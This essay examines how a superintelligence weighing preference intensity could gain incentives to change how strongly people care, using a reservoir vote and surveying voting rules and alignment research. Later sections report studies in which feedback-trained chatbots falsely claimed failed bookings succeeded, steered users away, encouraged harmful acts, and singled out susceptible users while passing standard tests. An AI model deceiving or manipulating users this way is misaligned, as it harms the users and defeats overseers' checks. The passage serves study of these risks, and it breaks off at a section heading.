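# When a superintelligence can change how strongly people care about the choices it weighs

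## What it means to weigh how strongly people care

A superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence that far outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. It could make decisions now left to governments, markets and households, so writers on AI safety have asked whose wishes it should follow. Some propose that it follow everyone's, by finding out what people want, combining their answers into a collective choice, and acting on that choice. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) places these proposals within social choice, the study of how groups turn their members' views into decisions. The main argument for them is procedural, that people should have a say in what affects them and that the engineers who build the system have no better claim than anyone else to set its values.

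The designers of a system that defers in this way must decide whose views count, how to find out what those views are, and how to combine them. Baum argues that they cannot leave these decisions to the system, because any way of consulting people already assumes an answer to each. The simplest way to combine views is to give each person one vote. Another is to give more weight to the views of people who care more. A system that did what people collectively chose under this second method would practise intensity-weighted deference.

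Counting votes equally and weighting them by how strongly people care can lead to different decisions. Suppose 100 people must decide whether to flood a valley to make a reservoir. Sixty favour flooding, each with a strength of 2 on a scale from 0 to 10, and forty oppose it, each with a strength of 4. If every vote counts equally, flooding wins 60 to 40. If each vote counts in proportion to its strength, flooding loses, because its supporters contribute 60 × 2 = 120 and its opponents contribute 40 × 4 = 160.

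### Direction, intensity, certainty and stake

A preference has a direction, which is the option a person prefers, and an intensity, which is how strongly they prefer it to the other. *Who cares?* (Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten, 2024) expresses both as one number between −1 and 1 for each person and each proposed reform. The sign gives the direction and the distance from zero gives the intensity, so someone at 0.2 and someone at 0.9 both support the reform, but the second cares much more. The closer the number is to 1, the more likely the person is to support the reform through action that takes time, effort or money, and the closer it is to −1, the more likely they are to oppose it in the same way. People near zero accept either result and don't join protests.

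The sacrifices people make are useful evidence of how strongly they care, but people don't always act on their strongest wishes. *The "Intensity" Problem and Democratic Theory* (Kendall and Carey, 1968) describes a man with his month's pay in hand who wishes above everything to disappear and start again, but goes home to his family out of duty. An observer who inferred his wishes from his actions would wrongly conclude that he most wanted to go home.

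Certainty, or how confident a person is of being right, is also different from how strongly they care. A villager may care desperately about the valley without knowing whether the reservoir would prevent a drought, and an engineer may be quite sure that it would but not much mind what happens. *Intense Preferences, Strong Beliefs and Democratic Decision-Making* (1988) draws a closely related distinction between intense wants and strongly held beliefs. Some political conflicts arise because people want different things, others because they disagree about whether a policy would work or whether it is proper. The article questions whether intensity is relevant at all to matters of judgement, and examines how far pressure groups, vote trading and point voting deserve criticism for failing to distinguish wants from beliefs. The reservoir numbers also fail to distinguish them. A 4 might record attachment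 to the valley or a firm belief that the engineers have miscalculated, and strong feeling is poor evidence that they have.

A person's stake is how much the choice would affect their life, regardless of how they feel about it. A farmer whose house stands on the valley floor has a large stake even if he has resigned himself to losing it. A walker who visits once a year may feel far more strongly but would lose only an afternoon's pleasure. How closely feelings appear to match stakes depends partly on elicitation, which means any method of finding out what people want and how much, including questions, votes, payments and observation of what they do. When Cavaillé and colleagues asked Americans how strongly they supported various policies, the answers gave only limited information about who stood to benefit. When respondents instead had to spend a fixed budget of votes across ten issues, their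 votes helped distinguish people who would benefit from a policy from those it would not affect.

A weight is the number that sets how much someone's preference counts in the collective decision. None of these quantities is a weight until a decision rule uses it as one. A head count gives everyone a weight of 1. Intensity-weighted deference sets each person's weight by intensity, and a different rule might set it by stake.

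### The apathetic majority and the intense minority

Democratic theorists were arguing about how to treat differences in how strongly people care long before anyone connected the issue with machines. In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), the political scientist Robert Dahl considered a case in which a bare majority slightly prefers one option while a bare minority very strongly prefers the other. He wrote, in a passage that Kendall and Carey quote, that probably no one would advocate majority rule for every situation.

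Kendall and Carey open with an example in which two couples have finished dinner and must choose between bridge, the cinema, chamber music on the radio, and conversation. Three have mild preferences. The fourth, Mr Smith, is exhausted, has listened to chamber music all afternoon while working, and cares enormously about just sitting and talking. Kendall and Carey report that some theorists find the answer easy. These theorists think Smith should have his way because that is fairer and less likely to cause a quarrel.

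Fairness and stability are separate reasons for giving weight to how strongly people care, and they can favour different people. As Kendall and Carey read him, Dahl gave no ethical ground for departing from majority rule and relied on the value of stability. They themselves think that a political system that overrides intense preferences risks instability and loses cooperation it needs, but they explicitly reject the view that such preferences should prevail just because they are intense. An argument from stability favours people who are able and willing to cause disruption. Those will often be the people who care most, but the argument doesn't support a passionate group that is too weak to disrupt anything.

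The ethical case for weighing intensity comes from utilitarianism, which holds that the right choice is the one that does the most good in total, adding up everyone's gains and losses. If the intensity of a preference measures how much good satisfying it does, a head count leaves out information needed to find that total. The economist John Harsanyi, whose essay "Morality and the theory of rational behaviour" appears in Sen and Williams's collection *Utilitarianism and beyond*, defended a view of this kind by imagining a chooser with an equal chance of being any member of society. In the reservoir decision, she would have a 60% chance of being a supporter who cares at 2 and a 40% chance of being an opponent who cares at 4. Flooding offers an expected 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and keeping the valley offers 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, so she would keep the valley. The argument is good as long as intensity measures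 the good at issue, but people sometimes strongly want things that turn out not to benefit them.

It is unclear whether any voting rule could deliver this result. According to Wikisum's *Dahl*, an anonymous set of graduate-student notes on the book, Dahl examined judicial review and the equal representation of the American states in the Senate, and concluded that no constitutional or procedural rule could solve the intensity problem. The Senate would fail because it gives extra weight to residents of small states, who may or may not be the people who care more. A system that could measure intensity directly would at least not have to use where people live as a crude proxy for it.

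### The case for equal votes

Counting heads has advantages besides simplicity. The law-review article *Five to Four* (2014), which is about why courts decide by bare majorities, lists the usual defences of majority decision in democracies: it is efficient, it is a way of reaching the objectively best decision, and it respects political equality.

All three are reasons against weighing intensity, to different degrees. A weighted count requires measuring something in each voter that no one else can inspect, while a head count requires only one easily checked fact. The defence from good decisions applies when voters are judging a question that has a right answer. If each voter is more likely than not to be right and they judge independently, a majority is even more likely to be right, and giving extra votes to the most agitated does not help. The defence from political equality is the hardest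 to answer. Under the weighted count, a supporter of the reservoir has half the say of her neighbour across the valley, and she can regain parity only by getting more worked up. People with placid temperaments would have less say on every question throughout their lives.

Critics of majority rule reply, according to the encyclopedia entry *Majority Rule*, that a bare majority doesn't treat people equally either, because it gives the losing minority no weight when it could have given a proportionate one. A voting rule can also give everyone the same means of expressing how strongly they care. *A Simple Scheme to Improve the Efficiency of Referenda* (Casella and Gelman, 2008) studies referenda in which each voter has one regular vote on every proposal and a single bonus vote to add to any of them. This rule treats all voters symmetrically and still gives strong minority preferences more weight.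 So both sides can claim equality, but they disagree about whether equal weight should go to each person or to each unit of caring.

Still, the head count has one advantage over such schemes because it depends only on which side people are on. No one can gain by pretending to care more than they do, or by making others care more without winning anyone over.

### Comparing one person's intensity with another's

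The totals of 160 and 120 are meaningful only if an opponent's 4 represents twice as much caring as a supporter's 2. Nothing in either person's behaviour guarantees this, because multiplying every number on a supporter's private scale by 1.5 changes neither how she ranks her options nor which gambles she accepts. It does raise her contribution to the sum from 2 to 3. If a 2 from each of the sixty supporters represents as much caring as a 3 from an opponent, the correct total is 180 to 160 and the valley should be flooded.

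Surveys constantly run into the problem of comparing how strongly different people care. Cavaillé and colleagues ask whether two respondents who bought the same number of votes for a proposal, at the same price, can be presumed to care about it equally, and they point out that people also mean different things by "extremely important". *Preference intensity measurement*, a review in operations research, notes that critics had argued for sixty years that the concept of preference intensity has no substantive meaning, and traces much of the controversy to inadequate measurement procedures. DeMeyer and Plott (1971), in *A Welfare Function Using "Relative Intensity" of Preference*, separate the problem of finding a measure of intensity from that of building it into a voting process. They set the first problem aside by assuming that someone has already chosen a measure that behaves like the positive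 real numbers. That is reasonable for a mathematical paper, but a system that has to act would need to solve both problems.

Adding intensities therefore requires a common scale, and there are several candidates:

- Set each person's best option at 10 and the worst at 0. This treats everyone's range of feeling as equal. With only two options, though, everybody cares at the full 10, the totals are 600 to 400, and the head count has come back under another name.
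- Give everyone the same budget of points to spread over many decisions. A person's intensity about the valley then depends on what else is on the menu, meaning the set of options put to people at one time.
- Ask what people would pay. The rich then care more about nearly everything.

A brain scan would not solve the problem of comparing how strongly different people care, because someone would still have to decide that equal readings mean equal caring. *Intensinist Social Welfare and Ordinal Intensity-Efficient Allocations* (2020) considers how to distribute items when we can compare only who prefers an item more, not by how much. When two people prefer the same item and a swap is possible, the item should go to the one who prefers it more. Someone still has to choose the criterion for comparing people, and an allocation that meets this condition may not exist.

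Baum also raises the problem of sacred values, which people refuse to trade off against anything. If one resident holds that no one may ever flood a graveyard and another that no one may ever deny a town water, an accurate measurement might assign infinite strength to both views. Capping the scale at 10 makes it possible to add them up, but misdescribes how strongly both residents care.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

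Weighing strength appears in one of the best-known proposals for what a superintelligence should do. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) suggests that the system should act on what humankind would want under better conditions than the present ones. He explains "extrapolated" with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and decides on box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, when it is in box B. Yudkowsky distinguishes this decision from Fred's volition, which is the choice of box B he would have made had he known the facts. Extrapolating means working out what Fred would want if he knew more, had thought faster and for longer, had become more the person he wishes he were, and had developed further in the company of other people.

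The system acts where these extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky calls this agreement coherence and says it is more than a majority vote. It rises as more people agree and falls as more disagree. It also rises when people support their wishes "with stronger emotions or more settled philosophy", which covers both intensity and something closer to certainty. A minor and muddled preference of 60% of humanity, he writes, might be countered by a strong and unmuddled one of 10%. A muddled preference contradicts itself, as when someone would complain both about getting a banana and about not getting it. If strength simply multiplied numbers, the 10% would have to care more than six times as much as the 60% to prevail. Yudkowsky offers no such formula, and the larger group's muddle would reduce how much more the 10% had to care. He also wants coherence to be easier to counter than to create, so that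 the system responds more readily to "no" than to "yes". On that principle, the people who want to save the valley would have an advantage over those who want to flood it, even if both groups were the same size and cared equally.

Baum reads the 60% and 10% clause as hinting that strength of preference should help settle conflicts that rankings alone cannot. Yudkowsky never firmly committed to this. Later in his paper, he demotes his rules about coherence to auxiliary ones, which might or might not belong in the system's starting procedure, because he fears that built-in compromise would be almost impossible to remove. Arbital's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* repeats that a few strong preferences may balance many weak opposite ones. For example, hardly anyone would gain much from hurting animals in a world run by a superintelligence, so a small group strongly opposed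 to it should be able to prevent it.

Giving power to a few people who care intensely can also harm everyone else, as Yudkowsky acknowledged in a note added to that account in 2023, crediting the point to Thomas Cederborg. Suppose the parties bargain, and a lottery makes one of them dictator if they fail to agree. If 1% of the population sincerely wanted to create hell for everybody else, and hell were a hundred times as bad as heaven is good, the rest might concede the entire future to avoid a 1% chance of hell. Yudkowsky considered this reason enough to reject the lottery as the starting point for bargaining.

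### When the weights can move

If the sixty supporters in the reservoir example come to care at a strength of 2.7 instead of 2, their total rises from 120 to 162. The opponents' total is still 160, so the valley is flooded. A head count would still be 60 to 40, because nobody has changed sides.

Many ordinary events, like a dry summer, could cause such a shift, but so could a superintelligence when it consults people. It decides what to tell them about the reservoir, how to phrase the question and which options to offer, and any of these may affect how much they care. It therefore helps produce the intensities it then includes in the count. A system with some interest in the outcome might have a motive to do this, but the same thing can happen without a motive, as long as people listen to the system.

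Yudkowsky faced a similar problem in 2004. His system was meant to predict what people would later value, but its own output would be one of the main forces shaping that future. He wrote that he was still working out how to order the steps to avoid an infinite recursion. Arbital likewise argues against simply asking a superintelligence to predict what civilisation will think in a thousand years, because the system itself affects the answer.

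Influence is any change in preferences or intensities that the system causes, whether good or bad. Manipulation is illegitimate influence, and people disagree about how much influence counts as illegitimate. If the system truthfully told the sixty supporters that their wells would fail within ten years, and their intensity rose to 2.7 as a result, few people would call that manipulation. A false warning could add the same 42 points, and no one could tell from the totals alone whether the warning was true.

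## Why a system that can change the weights may have reason to do so

Whether a system has a motive to change how much people care depends on what its designers built it to achieve. One obvious goal is to satisfy people's preferences as fully as possible, with stronger preferences counting for more. To write this down, let wᵢ be the intensity of person i's preference, and let sᵢ(x) be +1 if they get their way under option x and −1 if they don't. The system then looks for the option with the highest total:

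W(x) = w₁s₁(x) + w₂s₂(x) + … + wₙsₙ(x)

In the reservoir example, saving the valley scores 40 × 4 − 60 × 2 = +40, because the forty opponents win and the sixty supporters lose. Flooding it scores −40. A system that can only choose between the two options will save the valley, which is also the result of the weighted count.

Suppose the system can also change the intensities. If person i comes to care one point more, W changes by sᵢ(x), which is +1 for a winner and −1 for a loser. The total rises when winners care more and when losers care less. With complete control, the system would raise every winner to 10 and lower every loser to 0, whichever option it chose. Flooding would then score 60 × 10 = 600 and saving the valley 40 × 10 = 400, so the system would flood the valley. The option with more winners would always score higher, whatever intensities people started with. This is the same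 result as a head count, which the designers chose weighting to avoid.

The system has reason to change how strongly people care well before it has enough influence to change the decision. If it can move each person's intensity by only one point, saving the valley scores 40 × 5 − 60 × 1 = 140 and flooding it scores 60 × 3 − 40 × 3 = 60. The system still saves the valley, but it raises its score by 100 by making forty people care more and sixty care less. Flooding scores higher only when the system can move each person by more than about 3.3 points. Until then, someone who checked only its decisions would find no fault with them. Since a one-point change in intensity counts the same for everyone, the system does best by starting with the people who are easiest to move if influencing them takes effort.

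The system's reasons for changing the weights depend on how it scores a win and a loss. If the weights are fixed, it makes no difference whether a loss counts as −1 or as 0, because the same option wins either way. If the system can change the weights, scoring a win as 1 and a loss as 0 gives it reason to make winners care more, but none to make losers care less. A system that scores a win as 0 and a loss as −1 has reason only to make losers care less. With complete control over the weights, this second system could reach its best possible score of 0 under either option, so it would have no reason to prefer one. A designer who picked one of these scales for convenience would therefore also be choosing whose feelings the system has reason to change.

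A farmer who has stopped caring about his house adds nothing to the losses in W, although the house is still under water. A utilitarian who takes intensity as a measure of good might see nothing wrong with this, since 600 is better than 40 and consoling people who have lost is normally a kindness. Someone who thinks only felt satisfaction matters can accept the result, but someone who wanted to weigh intensity because it is evidence of what matters to people can't, because the system itself produced that evidence.

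### Which systems have this incentive

The derivation covers a system that maximises W and calculates it from people's intensities after influencing them. Intensity-weighted deference doesn't require that goal. A system could do whatever the weighted count favours without aiming for a high total, and an extra point of intensity would then have no value to it.

A system that defers to the count but also has a favourite outcome, perhaps because its owner sells concrete, would have a different motive for changing intensities from a maximiser of W. To get the valley flooded, it need only raise the supporters' intensity to about 2.7 or lower the opponents' to just under 3, and then it can stop. If it wanted the valley saved, it could leave everyone alone, because that side is already winning. A maximiser of W has reason to continue until everyone is at one end of the scale. The system with a favourite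 may well change people's feelings less but damage the decision more, because all its influence pushes towards the same result.

Designers could also have the system treat the weights as given, measuring intensities before it does anything else and using those numbers in W whatever people come to feel later. A supporter whose intensity rose from 2 to 10 would still count as 2, so the system would gain nothing directly by raising it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, agree that scoring by initial preferences removes direct incentives of this kind, but show that it can leave indirect ones. Sometimes the system can achieve the result that scores best by people's original preferences only if those people change. Suppose the opponents originally wanted the valley to be farmed as it always has been, and their children would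 rather move to the city. A system that holds to the original wish has reason to make the children want to stay.

Finally, a system might change how strongly people care without aiming to. It might begin every summary of the reservoir plan with the risk of drought because that is the shortest point to explain, and the sixty supporters might care more as a result. Such a system has no reason to seek or avoid the most effective wording, but a habit of putting dangers first would push many decisions in the same direction.

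### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues put the problem in a general mathematical form, starting from the Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that acts repeatedly. It has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function that scores each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy has the highest expected total reward over a given number of steps, called the horizon.

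Unlike in that model, the reward function in a Dynamic Reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, can change. Carroll and colleagues define a DR-MDP as ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩, where S is the set of states and A the set of actions, as before, and Θ is the set of "cognitive states" a person can be in. A cognitive state θ includes anything that affects how the person evaluates what the system does, such as their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the transition function T now determines the next cognitive state as well as the next state of the world. An action can therefore change the world, the person or both, and the same person may score the same action differently at different times. The model can also represent changes in intensity, since a villager might want to save the valley at 4 in one cognitive state and at 10 in another. It describes a single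 person, though Carroll and colleagues think it could be adapted to the changing preferences of a whole society.

Someone then has to decide which version of the person does the scoring. A natural choice is to score each step by how the person feels at that step and add up the scores. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward, and argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time implicitly use it. A system that calculates W from people's current intensities scores people the same way.

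Carroll and colleagues' main example concerns Bob, who is either in his natural state or in an influenced state in which he believes conspiracy theories. At each step the system can show him conspiracy content, which puts or keeps him in the influenced state, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. Bob scores being shown the content at −100 in his natural state and +100 in his influenced state. In a companion example that they describe as mathematically identical, the person in the original state scores doing nothing at +10.

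With these numbers, a system that looks one step ahead leaves Bob alone. Over two steps, showing him the content both times gives a total reward of −100 + 100 = 0, and leaving him alone gives 20. Over three steps the totals are 100 and 30, and over ten steps they are 800 and 100. So for any horizon longer than two steps, a system that maximises real-time reward turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keeps him one. Natural Bob would object to this at the outset and would want the system never to show him such content, even if he came to like it.

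Influenced Bob takes the opposite view and would want the system to show him the content even if he stopped believing it. No policy is best under both of Bob's reward functions, a situation Carroll and colleagues call normatively ambiguous. The numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on them. If influenced Bob scored the content at only 5, influencing him would never increase the reward, since leaving him alone earns 10.

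The companion example has exactly the same states, actions and rewards as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want, but once she is energised she is glad of the nudges and wants them to continue. Many people who would condemn the system that influences Bob would approve of the trainer, or at least hesitate to condemn it. A designer can use the calculation to work out whether a system has reason to influence someone, but needs another basis for judging whether the influence is legitimate.

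### How far ahead the system looks

Bob's case suggests that long horizons are dangerous, and Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem to that effect for one class of cases. In these cases, the person has two possible reward functions, an initial one and a changed one. There are finitely many states, and every action has a certain outcome. The person changes only if the system takes a specific influencing action, and the change is permanent. The system can reach a state where that action is available. Suppose that, after the change, some policy earns a higher long-run average real-time reward than any policy could earn without it. Then, if the horizon is long enough, every optimal policy influences the person.

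Influencing people may lose the system many points at first, but it loses them only once and then benefits at every later step. If it loses 1,000 points and afterwards earns half a point more per step, it recovers the loss after 2,000 steps. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to Bob, who reverts to his natural state whenever the system does nothing, but the same reasoning works for him because the system can keep showing him the content.

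The theorem describes what would be optimal, and doesn't guarantee that a system trained in practice would discover the optimal influence. It counts any departure from what would have happened with an inactive system as influence, including a welcome one. It also applies only if influence makes the person easier to please on average. A maximiser of W can easily meet that condition, because there is nearly always some winner who could care more.

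In the reservoir example, suppose the system calculates W once a year from that year's intensities, and needs one year to bring all the winners to 10 and all the losers to 0. If it looks only one year ahead, it compares +40 for saving the valley with −40 for flooding it, and saves it. If it looks two years ahead, saving the valley gives 40 + 400 = 440 and flooding it gives −40 + 600 = 560, so it floods the valley and accepts a year of net dissatisfaction for the higher total.

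Making the system look only one step ahead prevents some influence, but not all of it. The system can't learn to carry out a plan that takes longer than its horizon, such as gradually teaching people to see the valley differently, and it won't give up reward now for later rewards it doesn't count. But some influence increases reward immediately. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets more engagement from users now but leaves them disillusioned with the recommendations later. A system with a horizon of one step chooses clickbait every time, while one that looks further ahead counts the later losses and avoids it. They report that avoiding clickbait was one of the reasons YouTube explored longer horizons.

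When a system consults people, its influence may well be of this immediate kind. An alarming sentence just before the question could make supporters care more strongly within the same step, and any loss of trust would come later, after the period a short-sighted system takes into account. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people, and the eight alternative objectives they compare all have flaws.

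### Russell on changing what people want

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of Carroll's co-authors, had already raised the problem in *Human Compatible* (2019), a book for general readers. He describes the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. Designers typically build them to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item. Russell argues that such an algorithm does better by changing users so that their clicks become more predictable than by just learning what they like, and that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable. He also lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. That is a much larger claim than the point about incentives, which could be right even if social media had little effect on politics.

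Later in the book, he says that an intelligent machine might deliberately modify human preferences to make them easier to satisfy. His later essay *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) adds that the machine might do this gradually, by subtly influencing a person's surroundings, and compares this with the way culture and propaganda bring people to comply with existing power structures. He is concerned with changes to which option people prefer as well as how strongly they prefer it. If a maximiser of W could also change which side people take, it could make all 100 residents want the same thing at an intensity of 10 and score 1,000, whether that meant flooding the valley or saving it.

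Russell thinks a rule that machines must never change human preferences would be impossible to follow, because the mere existence of a useful robot would affect what people want. He proposes instead that machines learn people's meta-preferences, which are their preferences about how their own preferences may change. These concern the process of change, because someone who wants their preferences to change in a specific direction often has the new preference already. In his example, Harriet says she would like to want less cake. She already prefers a future with less cake but lacks the ability to act on that preference.

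The processes Russell has in mind include travelling widely, joining a community that explores many moral traditions, and spending time alone thinking about life. He calls them preference-neutral, meaning that people who go through them don't expect to end up with any particular view. He grants that some will dispute the label. He also grants that a neutral process, such as hitting oneself on the head, can be undesirable, since few people expect it to improve their preferences.

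The proposal gives residents a sensible way to tell some kinds of influence from others. They might accept coming to care more through a public debate or a walk through the valley, and reject a month of reminders tailored to their anxieties. But a process that favours neither opinion can still decide a weighted count. If a long debate made all 100 residents care 3 points more without changing anyone's mind, the supporters would have 60 × 5 = 300 points and the opponents 40 × 7 = 280, and the valley would be flooded. Meta-preferences can also be influenced, and a system with reason to change how much people care about the valley may have reason to make them mind such changes less.

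Russell uses "preference engineering" for a different case, in which people deliberately reshape one another's preferences. He imagines social and educational reforms that would increase altruism and reduce sadism, pride and envy, and asks whether we should recruit machines to help. He finds the idea tempting but warns that doing it on a global scale is risky and calls for extreme caution. Here the motive would belong to the people giving the orders. A government short of water could instruct a system to make residents enthusiastic about the reservoir, and the system might do it even with no incentive of its own.

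### Training chatbots on users' approval

All these arguments concern what a system would benefit from doing, and leave open whether ordinary training would lead it to do so. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) investigated this with chatbots in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started mainly from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model already trained to avoid harmful replies. It held conversations of one or two exchanges with simulated users, played by other copies of the model or by GPT-4o-mini, who rated its replies. The researchers then trained it to produce more replies like the highest-rated ones and fewer like the lowest-rated ones, and repeated the process until the ratings levelled off.

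The experiments used 128,000 opening prompts in four settings: therapy, ticket booking, advice for people considering something harmful for the first time, and political questions. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training went on. The therapy chatbot encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, and the political chatbot agreed with users however extreme their opinions were.

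The ticket-booking case is the closest match to the incentive in W. The booking tool returned an error that users couldn't see, and they tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, and also to discourage users from taking the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. These users were going to be disappointed, and the chatbot could get better ratings by making them want the ticket less. When the researchers had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to steer users away from booking instead.

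The advice setting works more like Bob's case. Simulated users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying smoking. If they went ahead, they had a good experience, which could improve their later ratings in the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and users became much more likely to go ahead. It was rewarded in the second exchange for having changed the person in the first. Williams and colleagues concede that this set-up is unrealistic, because they arranged for the harmful choice to turn out pleasantly.

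They also tested whether the chatbot would single out susceptible people. In the therapy setting, they made only 2% of users willing to reward harmful replies. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from what they revealed about themselves and behaved badly towards them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In the valley, 2% would be two of the hundred residents. Raising two supporters from 2 to 10 adds 16 points, which wouldn't close the 40-point gap on the reservoir question but could decide a closer one. Few people would notice. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored no worse than the original model. Mixing in safety training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data.

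The chatbot's written reasoning didn't help much in detecting the problem. Williams and colleagues let one of the trained therapy chatbots write out its reasoning before replying, and it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. They caution that such text may not reflect how the model arrives at its replies.

These experiments are good evidence that ordinary training can teach a system to find and exploit users who reward being influenced, even when the system looks only one or two exchanges ahead. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar behaviour. The results are much weaker evidence about long horizons. When the researchers tried conversations of up to ten exchanges, training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly. They attributed this to the weakness of their training method.

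The more serious limitation is that the experiments had no real users. Williams and colleagues simulated users who would reward bad behaviour, and argue that it is enough for a small fraction of real people to resemble them. That seems plausible, but the experiments can't establish it. They point to a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real people, though with less at stake. Williams and colleagues also didn't measure how strongly users cared about their choices. They recorded users' ratings of the chatbot and users' actions, so they can't say how much less a discouraged traveller wanted to see New York.

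## How far a change in intensity moves the result under different voting rules

How much a system can achieve by changing how strongly people care depends on the voting rule. If every supporter of the reservoir comes to care a little more, the decision changes under some rules and stays the same under others. The system could run a broad campaign that raises the intensity of all sixty supporters by the same small amount, or a targeted one that pushes a few to the top of the scale and leaves the rest unchanged. For each rule, we can work out how large the broad increase must be, or how many people the targeted campaign must reach, to change the result.

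### Head counts and medians

Under a head count, flooding wins 60 to 40 no matter how strongly anyone feels. Eleven of its supporters would have to change sides to save the valley, because ten would only produce a tie.

A median rule asks each person to name a point on a scale and adopts the middle one. *Proxy Voting for Better Outcomes* (2016) compares it with the mean rule, which adopts the average. Suppose five residents choosing the height of the dam want 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 metres. The median and the mean are both 20. If someone persuades the last resident to ask for 90 metres, the mean rises to 30 but the median stays at 20. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, presents a general form of the median rule as strategy-proof, meaning nobody can get a better result by misreporting what they want. This holds if each person has one favourite point and likes other points less the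 further they are from it.

When there are only two options, such as flooding the valley or saving it, a median rule gives the same result as a majority vote. More than half the residents support flooding, so if each supporter counts as +2 and each opponent as −4, the median is +2 and flooding wins. It would still win if the supporters barely cared and every opponent were at −10, because the median would still be positive.

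### Adding up intensities, with and without a cap

Under the raw sum, which adds up the intensities on each side, the vote to save the valley wins by 160 to 120. A broad campaign could reverse this by raising all 60 supporters on the losing side from 2 to just over 160 ÷ 60 = 2.67. A targeted campaign needs to raise only six of them from 2 to 10, which brings their side's total to 54 × 2 + 6 × 10 = 168. None of the six has to change sides. If the scale had no upper limit, raising a single supporter to 43 could reverse the result.

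A lower cap makes targeting harder. If no one can count for more than 5, raising a supporter from 2 adds at most 3 points, so the campaign has to reach 14 people instead of 6. The cap does not stop the broad campaign, which still succeeds by raising supporters to an average of 2.67. If the system pushes everyone up to the cap, only the number of people on each side matters, and flooding wins 300 to 200.

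With a cap of 4, a targeted campaign would have to reach 21 people. But any cap below 4 also reduces the opponents' total. At a cap of 3 the two sides tie at 120, and below 3 flooding wins without any campaign. The cap that best resists targeting therefore equals the opponents' own intensity, which the designers would have to know before asking anyone.

Another weakness of adding up reported intensities is that people can exaggerate them without penalty. A supporter who feels 2 can write 10 to help her side. *Equilibria and Group Welfare in Vote Trading Systems* (2024) points out that voters have reason to claim that every issue is of the highest importance. If all the residents did this, the rule would become a head count, even if the system had influenced no one.

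*A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility* (2023) proves that, under its assumptions, only a dictatorship can be efficient and give voters reason to be honest when money can't change hands. A rule is efficient in this sense if no other rule would serve some voters better on average without serving others worse. *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society* (2025) considers rules that treat all voters alike and make honesty each voter's best policy when the others are honest. With two voters, no such rule can use intensities to do better than some form of majority rule, but the paper constructs examples with more voters in which one can.

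### Quadratic voting

A voting rule can discourage exaggeration by making people spend credits on their votes. *Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2018) proposes giving each voter a stock of "voice credits" to spend across many decisions. Each additional vote on a decision takes more credits than the one before. Casting v votes takes v² credits, so one vote takes 1 credit, two take 4 and three take 9.

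The rule sets the cost by squaring the number of votes so that people buy votes in proportion to how much they care. Suppose a voter values getting her way at 2u credits, and let p be the chance that one more vote changes the decision. Buying v votes then gives her an expected benefit of 2puv and costs v². She should keep buying until the benefit of a little more voting, 2pu, equals its cost, 2v, which happens at v = pu votes. If p is the same for everyone, someone who cares twice as much buys twice as many votes, and the side with the greater total intensity wins.

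The number of votes a person buys is proportional to how strongly they care only when the price is quadratic. If v votes cost v to the power a, a voter who cares with intensity u buys votes in proportion to u to the power 1/(a − 1). With a cubic price, someone who cares four times as much buys only twice as many votes. As a grows very large, everyone buys about one vote, as in a head count. As a falls towards 1, small differences in intensity produce enormous differences in votes, until the voter who cares most decides the result alone. Lalley and Weyl prove that only a quadratic price gives the right decision for every set of values and every p, where p is the chance that one more vote changes the result.

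The proof assumes that all voters agree on p, and that there are enough other decisions, each minor enough, for a saved credit to have a steady value. It also assumes that the credits have been shared out fairly, so that a credit's worth of caring counts the same whoever spends it, which stipulates an answer to the problem of comparing people.

Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, drop the assumption that p is the same for everyone and model rational voters whose values are drawn independently from a known distribution with fixed limits. Nearly all voters still buy votes roughly in proportion to their values. But when one side is expected to win, the other may include an "extremist", who cares almost as much as the distribution allows and buys enough votes to overturn the result alone. The chance of having such a voter falls roughly in proportion to the size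 of the electorate, and the expected loss disappears as the electorate grows. A superintelligence could undermine both findings. If it talked to everyone, it would move their values together, so they would no longer be independent, and it could also try to create an extremist.

In the reservoir example, suppose each supporter spends 4 credits to buy 2 votes, and each opponent spends 16 to buy 4. The result is 120 votes for flooding and 160 against, the same as under the raw sum. If the supporters come to care enough to spend 8 credits each, they buy about 2.83 votes each, or 170 in total, and flooding wins. The result tips when each supporter spends about 7.1 credits to buy 2.67 votes, which is the same intensity at which the raw sum tips. The price of votes discourages a supporter from claiming to care more than she does, but if the system has really made her care more, she will think the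 extra votes are worth buying.

### Whether quadratic voting measures intensity better than rating scales

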